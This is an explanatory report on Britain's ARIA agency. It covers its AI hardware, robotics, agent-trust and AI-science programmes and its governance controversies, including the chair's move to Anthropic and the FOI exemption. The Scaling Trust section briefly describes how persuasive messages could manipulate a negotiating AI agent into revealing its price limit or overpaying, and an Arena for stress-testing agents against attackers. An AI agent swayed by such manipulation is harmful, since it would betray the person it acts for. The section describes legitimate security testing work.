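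The other eight projects are developing new ways to do the calculations themselves. Fractile, a start-up, multiplies matrices with analogue circuits inside the memory, much like the resistor grid above. ARIA concedes that nobody knows whether this can be precise enough for training. KU Leuven is building processors for problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Rain AI, which has two of the projects, is using simulations to test whether analogue circuits can learn by settling into low-energy states.

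Normal Computing, an American start-up with a London team, has the most results so far. Its project concerns matrix inversion, which is like finding 1/k for a number k, but for a table of numbers. Some training methods that use inversion might work better than the usual one if inversion took less computation.

Normal inverts matrices by measuring random motion. When a spring is shaken continuously at random, it moves less if it is stiffer. Once the motion has settled into a steady jiggle, the average squared displacement is proportional to 1/k, where k is the spring's stiffness. A spring with k = 4 gives a quarter of the value for k = 1, so measuring the jiggle calculates 1/4. With several connected springs, multiplying the displacements in pairs and averaging the products gives the inverse of the whole matrix of stiffnesses.

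Normal first built an electrical version, a circuit board with eight connected oscillators, before the ARIA project began. Normal Computing's *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion* reports that the board inverted tiny matrices, four by four and eight by eight, and that the error generally shrank as it gathered more samples. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains that the circuit's natural noise was too faint to drive it, so the researchers added noise from a random-number generator. That used energy, and the board could not demonstrate the promised energy saving.

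With ARIA's support, Normal then made a silicon chip, CN101, in June 2025, and it produced data in its first test that August. It uses digital circuits, which Normal considers easier to scale up than the analogue board. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) describes CN101 as designed for inference in models that generate images and video, and as the start of a roadmap towards a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency.

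The CN101 chip exists and produces data, but it has not yet achieved the thousandfold energy saving that ARIA wants. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked inversion teams for answers accurate to within 1 per cent, in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative. Quanta reported in 2026 that outside experts had yet to assess the chip, and ARIA calls the result "only an early signal".

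Normal Computing expects a larger chip in 2026 and video generation in 2029, according to its *NORMAL ASICs*. It had earlier planned its video chip for late 2027 or early 2028. A fund run by Samsung led a $50 million investment in the company, bringing its total funding above $85 million.

### Why a better chip may not make a cheaper system

Suppose chips make up 60 per cent of a system's cost, and a new design makes them ten times cheaper. The chips now cost 6 per cent of the old total, but the memory, cables, power supply and cooling still cost 40 per cent. The total falls only to 46 per cent. In general, if chips have a share f of the cost and become k times cheaper, the remaining cost is:

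(1 − f) + f/k

Even if the chips were free, 40 per cent of this system's cost would remain. To make the system a thousand times cheaper, engineers would also have to make everything else at least 400 times cheaper.

The £4.4 million baseline left out network switches, optical cables and cooling, so a team could meet the target on paper while a real data centre saved far less. ARIA acknowledged that the figure was an underestimate and, in its calls for a benchmarking team, asked for cost models that include them.

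A new component can also be worth more in a complete system than bench tests suggest. A chip that uses little power needs less cooling and a smaller power supply. If it halved those other costs in the example, the total would fall to 26 per cent instead of 46. Nobody can tell in advance whether the rest of the system will increase or reduce a component's benefit, which is a good reason to build complete systems and measure them.

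### The Scaling Inference Lab

ARIA launched the Scaling Inference Lab for this purpose in February 2026. The lab builds racks of computers that each contain one unproven technology, runs real AI models on them and compares the results with commercial systems. It plans to build a new rack every six months. Start-ups have had few places to test their technology this way, because the big suppliers sell closed systems that leave little room for anyone else's parts.

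CommonAI, a collaborative computing venture launched in September 2025, runs the lab through its non-profit arm. ARIA has committed £50 million to the lab, including an initial grant of £16 million (CommonAI, 2026). The government's AI Hardware Plan added at least £20 million in June 2026. *Scaling Compute*, ARIA's page on the lab, lists £20 million from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This brings the lab's funding to about £70 million, but only ARIA's share counts towards the programme's budget of nearly £100 million. ARIA pays to integrate and test each new technology, and partners in future racks must match this with money or technical work.

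The lab has four clusters:

- **Quettaflop AI** is the partner for a test of older and cheaper graphics chips. The system divides a model into stages and passes work along a line of chips, which reduces the communication between them.
- **Callosum** is helping to combine different kinds of chip and assign each the work that suits it.
- **Oriole Networks** supplies optical switches, which can redirect light between chips within nanoseconds.
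- **Lumai** computes with light. Its advertised figures are 90 per cent less data-centre power and 50 times the processing speed.

Lumai's numbers are a vendor's claims, of the kind the lab exists to check. In September 2026 ARIA was still describing what the first three clusters were testing and gave no results. The older graphics chips could turn out to be good value, but they are far from the new physics Bramhavar began with.

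The lab also reverses two of the programme's early choices. Bramhavar had avoided inference because companies were already investing in it, but about half the budget now goes there. Optical computing, which was left out in 2024, now has its own cluster. Neither change is unreasonable, given how much AI now depends on inference. ARIA's better argument for the spending is that start-ups lacked an open place to test their hardware, since it can no longer call inference neglected.

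Bramhavar's term is ending, and ARIA is splitting the job. In November 2026 it was advertising for a Scaling Inference Lab Director, who will run the lab and work out its long-term funding and governance. According to the programme's main page, *Scaling Compute*, a new Programme Director will develop further programmes in Nature-Inspired Computation, which has absorbed Nature Computes Better.

That space also includes Claire Donoghue's Olfactory Perception, which seeks to give machines a general sense of smell. ARIA's *Nature-Inspired Computation* attributes slow progress to a lack of shared data and standards rather than of sensors. It therefore proposes a large dataset of chemical signals, with AI methods to interpret them. Possible uses include detecting disease and spoiled food.

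### Scaling Trust

Alex Obadia's programme, Scaling Trust, is about AI agents that act for different people and have no reason to trust one another. Both it and Safeguarded AI are in the Trust Everything, Everywhere space, but these agents may have to deal with each other without the proofs that Safeguarded AI seeks.

For example, a buyer's agent might be willing to pay up to £100, while a seller's agent will accept anything above £80. A deal is possible, but whichever agent reveals its limit first weakens its position. With existing cryptography, the two agents can run a joint calculation that reveals only whether their limits overlap. With a related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, the buyer's agent could show that it has enough money without disclosing its balance.

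These methods protect the calculation but not the agent's judgement. A persuasive message might still lead the buyer's agent to reveal its limit or pay £100 for something worth £50. No theorem about the cryptography would reveal that weakness, so somebody has to test the agents in action.

Scaling Trust will do this in what it calls the Arena. ARIA's *March update* describes the Arena as a testing ground for finding out how well current systems work. ARIA invited organisations to apply by 14 April 2026 to design, build and maintain it. The value of the tests will depend largely on how hard the attackers try, because surviving weak attacks proves very little about an agent.

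### AI that does science

ARIA also funds AI as a tool for research. Its AI Scientist initiative covers systems that do scientific work themselves. ARIA is using lessons from the initiative to bring AI models and automated laboratories into the rest of its research, which is part of the remit of its new round of Activation Partners.

In the same update, Matt Burnett of ARIA recommended an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory and used the results of each round to design the next. After six rounds, it had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent and raised the yield by 27 per cent, compared with the previous best. People still had to help, but Burnett considered it the closest thing he had seen to an AI running physical experiments alone and getting leading results.

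The Encode fellowship, which the investment firm Pillar VC runs with ARIA, places AI specialists in scientific research. It began in September 2025 and gives each fellow a year's salary and computing power.

One fellow, Edward Grant, worked on robots. His software uses a robot's existing control model, unchanged, to generate several possible actions. A second, smaller model predicts the outcome of each, and the software groups actions with similar predicted outcomes. The robot then takes an action from the largest group. According to Pillar VC's *Edward Grant*, the average success rate over eight tasks on a real robot rose from 66.8 to 87.5 per cent. This is a substantial gain without retraining, but eight tasks are too few to show how widely the method applies.

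### Robots

Jenny Read's Robot Dexterity programme starts from the view that robots' hardware has fallen behind their software. AI has improved quickly, but robots still cannot handle objects with the speed and precision of a human hand. The programme's budget has grown from £57 million to £94 million, almost as much as Scaling Compute's.

ARIA has funded 26 teams in start-ups, universities and large companies to develop new robot hardware. This work faces much the same difficulty as Scaling Compute, since a better finger or motor does not by itself make a useful robot. *Robot Dexterity* explains that ARIA expanded the programme to combine these components into complete systems ready for use in the field. ARIA has already invited bids to set standards and benchmarks, and is accepting proposals until 16 December 2026 from organisations that could help bring the robots into use.

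Read has since added a second programme, Robot Locomotion. *Robot Locomotion* (Read, 2026) measures robots against the thousands of people who walk the Yorkshire Three Peaks each year, covering 24 miles of rough ground while carrying food and spare clothes. Robots cannot yet match that combination of agility, range and robustness while carrying useful tools.

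## Accountability, conflicts of interest and criticism

Parliament set ARIA up to make decisions with few outside approvals, so most checks on the agency cover its finances and conduct, while its own staff choose the research. These checks came under strain in September 2026, when the chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic, the American AI company.

### Who checks ARIA

Clifford and Ilan Gur explained the system to MPs at a September 2025 hearing, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). The board debates how much risk the agency should take but stays out of decisions about programmes and projects. Clifford said the board was happy for a programme to fail completely but had no appetite for financial risk. The chief executive approves every major funding decision.

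The Treasury and the sponsoring department approved a single business case for ARIA at the start, so the agency does not need their permission for each programme. When it needs cash, its finance staff tell the department's finance team what the money is for. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, suggested that this amounted to "Send us 100 million quid, no questions asked." Clifford agreed that there was no approval process at that stage. The Treasury did examine ARIA's budgets closely during the spending review, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts.

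A framework agreement and a delegation agreement with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set the detailed terms. Clifford credited officials with respecting the spirit of these agreements as well as the letter. That may change, because the government announced in July 2026 that it would abolish DSIT, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) now sponsors ARIA and could apply the same rules more strictly.

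Parliamentary committees question ARIA's leaders roughly once a year. Patrick Vallance, when leaving his post as chief scientific adviser, urged MPs to call the chair if they wished but to leave the chief executive alone. Gur thought the hearings important, but said that very frequent ones would probably be boring because the research takes years.

### The freedom-of-information exemption

Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a public body. ARIA is exempt, although DARPA is subject to the equivalent American law. Successive governments have said that answering requests would slow ARIA down. Clifford similarly argued that requests would burden a small agency, and said he preferred an exempt ARIA that publishes a lot to one that is covered by the Act and publishes much less. But ARIA could answer requests and still publish as much as it does now. His argument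 about the burden is stronger, since DARPA has far more money and staff to deal with requests.

ARIA publishes programme theses, annual accounts, a corporate plan and quarterly disclosures. It has also published proposals and contracts for its climate-cooling programme. Democracy for Sale, a campaigning news site, used the accounts to report that Gur earned around £450,000 in the year to March 2024. The site wants ministers to end ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law, which it believes they could do with "the stroke of a pen". While the exemption remains, outsiders have no general right to see what ARIA chooses not to publish, such as emails about why a proposal was rejected.

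People do have a right to environmental information from ARIA, under separate regulations. The government told the Lords in July 2025 that ARIA complies with these and publishes all its responses, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). This helps people examine the climate research, but probably not most of the AI programmes.

### Clifford's job at Anthropic

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed whether he could remain chair and in August agreed safeguards with their department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic, and the company was not to gain from anything he learned at ARIA. The science minister, Chris McDonald, described these events in a letter to MPs on 18 September (McDonald, 2026).

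The appointment became public on 2 September. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that Clifford was to be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's two roles "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how officials had assessed it, how they would protect commercial information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Onwurah had been Labour's spokesperson on the ARIA bill in 2021, when she complained that Dominic Cummings had apparently refused to give evidence (Hansard, 2021).

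Clifford decided on 6 September to step down and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since Onwurah's letter had made it much harder for him to stay, though it did not call for his resignation.

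The critics worried about what Clifford knew as well as what he could decide. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, argued that an ARIA chair sees confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. Recusal is a poor remedy here because a chair who sits out a decision still knows the confidential information he has read.

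McDonald defended the safeguards and let Clifford stay until 6 November, under tighter rules. Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that might influence the AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit". ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during this time and had to report to the department every fortnight. The rule on decisions covered only disproportionate benefits, so Clifford might still have been free to discuss Scaling Compute, for example, because cheaper AI hardware could help every AI company.

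The minister did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, but he asked officials to consider how BIST could manage conflicts better. His department was due to start looking for a new chair during the transition. By early December the government had apparently not announced one, and it was unclear who was chairing the board.

Programme Directors pose a more direct risk of conflicts of interest than the chair, because they choose the projects. In 2025 Malthouse asked what would stop a director from joining an organisation they had funded. Gur replied that directors could not fund anything they had a financial interest in, but that ARIA was still writing its rules for departing directors. Under the planned rules, a director would have to tell ARIA and withdraw from related decisions as soon as job talks began. Gur hoped to take the policy to the board within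 about four weeks, and did not expect any of the first directors to leave for at least 18 months. The following spring, davidad handed over Safeguarded AI but stayed on as its technical adviser.

### American partners

Kathleen Fisher appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 8 September, the day after Clifford's announcement. She told peers that ARIA had played no part in the decision to let Clifford keep both roles, and that its chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency.

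Paul Drayson, a former science minister, was more concerned about the Activation Partners, most of them American, that ARIA pays to help commercialise its research. He feared they would become "acquisition partners", passing the best of ARIA's intellectual property to foreign investors, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). He argued that Britain's weakness was commercialising its discoveries, and cited a Lords report on science companies leaving the country.

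Fisher replied that the partners must set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She thought it mattered more that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investors came from, and added that keeping companies in Britain was not ARIA's job alone. A year earlier, Gur had told MPs that two leading seed investors had opened in Britain under the scheme.

These terms control where the partners spend the money but not who eventually owns the companies. A start-up could do all its research in Oxford and still sell to a buyer in California, and ARIA would have no vote on the sale because it takes no shares. That risk is worth taking for a start-up that would otherwise close, but Drayson's point is harder to answer when British investors would have backed the company anyway.

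Two weeks after the hearing, ARIA announced five more Activation Partners in *Building on what works and going further* (2026). The partners are part of a wider complaint about American recipients of ARIA funding. Darling cites a Democracy for Sale investigation which found that US technology firms and venture capital groups had received an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years.

ARIA's funding is also unevenly spread within Britain. By September 2025, more than half had gone to London and the south-east, and only 0.8 per cent to the West Midlands. Gur said that ARIA judges ideas by how well they fit the programme, regardless of the applicant's institution, and recalled a round of plant-biology seed grants in which no winner came from the south-east. He also admitted that early applicants had probably come disproportionately from that region. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA was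 "not where we want to be".

### Climate cooling and one person's judgement

ARIA's most disputed programme is Exploring Climate Cooling, led by Mark Symes. It has a budget of about £50 million and studies ways to deliberately cool the planet. Democracy for Sale notes that many scientists warn such research could distract from cutting emissions. ETC Group (2026), which campaigns on the risks of new technologies, lists geoengineering among several high-risk fields in ARIA's portfolio that it says were on the margins of science fiction only a few years ago.

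Gur told MPs that Symes had changed the programme considerably after early feedback. Applicants received explicit limits on what they could do, and Gur said that no project releases toxic chemicals into the environment. A committee of international experts reviewed every proposal that ARIA wanted to fund and advised Gur, who made the final decision. Committee members can see all information about the projects and voice concerns publicly without asking permission.

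They cannot stop a project. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, pressed Gur on this and said that many people in AI ethics want a clear point at which somebody can refuse to go ahead. Gur answered that a veto would bring back the caution of committee decisions.

That is a good argument when mainly money is at risk. If Bramhavar backs a bad chip, ARIA loses its investment and somebody else can try again. The case for an independent veto is much stronger for an outdoor climate experiment, which might affect people who never agreed to it. A public warning would embarrass ARIA, but the chief executive could still ignore it.

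The programme continued after the controversy. Gardner believed that some of the work had been "brought down", but ARIA later said it had closed none of the projects. Clifford said the episode had been unpleasant for staff, but he was glad it had happened early because the Science Secretary had publicly defended the agency's independence.

A programme director's opinion carries unusual weight at ARIA. Gur described a reviewer who could not understand why ARIA would reject the best scientist in a field, while the director preferred a junior researcher's idea because it fitted the programme better. Still, critics can overstate how far a programme depends on one person, because directors use outside reviewers and the chief executive can turn a programme down.

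Research on ARPA-E, the American energy agency where Gur once worked, suggests that this is typical of the model. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Such managers take risks that averaging reviewers' scores would rule out, but this alone does not make them good judges of which risks to take.

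Directors also need to notice when they are wrong. They review each team every quarter and rate projects red, amber or green. Within six months of launching Scaling Compute, Bramhavar decided two of its projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. The cancelled £18 million award in Safeguarded AI is a larger example.

### Research without a customer

Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist, gave evidence on the ARIA bill to the Public Bill Committee in 2021. His 2019 paper with Erica Fuchs and colleagues, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, concluded that the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on young technologies that existing funders serve badly. ARIA looks for neglected technologies, but as an agency it has no mission comparable to that of DARPA, which can develop a technology knowing that the US military may buy it.

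Gur saw the lack of one as an advantage in hiring. Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved from Stanford to become a Programme Director, wanted to found a field for engineering how living things use energy. He could think of no other agency that would let him. The Business and Trade Committee (2025) also heard that ARIA deliberately makes long-term, unfashionable bets that the government's industrial strategy does not prescribe.

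A director can still look for users. Under Safeguarded AI, the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca are studying whether mathematical guarantees could let AI control drug manufacturing. AstraZeneca may be a demanding and useful partner, but it has no obligation to buy the result. ARIA's links with possible customers in government are also indirect. Clifford said ARIA usually reached other departments through DSIT, so it now has to rebuild that channel through BIST.

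### Short programmes and distant results

Gardner, a former scientist, also doubted whether programmes of three to five years were long enough, and the replies from Gur and Clifford did not reassure her. She said a team with a completely new idea might only just have got its apparatus to work after three years. Gur called this a real tension. He described a programme as a sprint towards one large step, after which ARIA could fund a second or even a third. Clifford worried more about dependence on ARIA, and said a programme had failed if nobody else wanted to continue the work after five years.

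Gur's own example supports her. DARPA funded mRNA technology, and evidence that it could be useful in immunology came a few years later. The technology only proved its value in the pandemic, about a decade after the work began. Under Clifford's test, an agency might have judged the work a failure if no other funder had seen its promise in time.

More systematic evidence comes from ARPA-E. Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues (*Nature Energy*, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded start-ups produced more patents than every comparison group. They also did better in business than applicants the agency had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups. The sample is small and comes from the agency's early days, but the results suggest that an ARPA-style grant is better at producing inventions than at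 getting them to market. This is a good reason for ARIA to have Activation Partners, whatever their nationality.

ARIA is hard to judge early. Research Professional News noted that the agency had spent only £16.5 million on research in its first two years. Gur replied that it had needed time to hire people and had already committed about £400 million, to be paid out over several years. Spending is a measure of how fast ARIA is moving, but it shows very little about whether the agency chose well.

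In the meantime, ARIA looks for new technical capabilities, new research communities, and talented people and investors moving into its fields. By September 2025, Gur could cite about seven new start-ups. These are reasonable early signs, but money attracts people and companies even to ideas that later fail.

Clifford proposed a more ambitious test, that ARIA should start a programme only if its success would justify the whole agency even if everything else failed. Suppose ARIA runs 15 programmes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding on that scale. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. If its directors were half as good at choosing programmes, so that each programme had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would still be about 54 per cent.

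The public could learn little from a single major success about how well ARIA chooses what to fund, and a complete failure might be bad luck. It would learn more from records of why directors funded some projects and stopped others, but ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information law lets the agency decide how many of those records to release.
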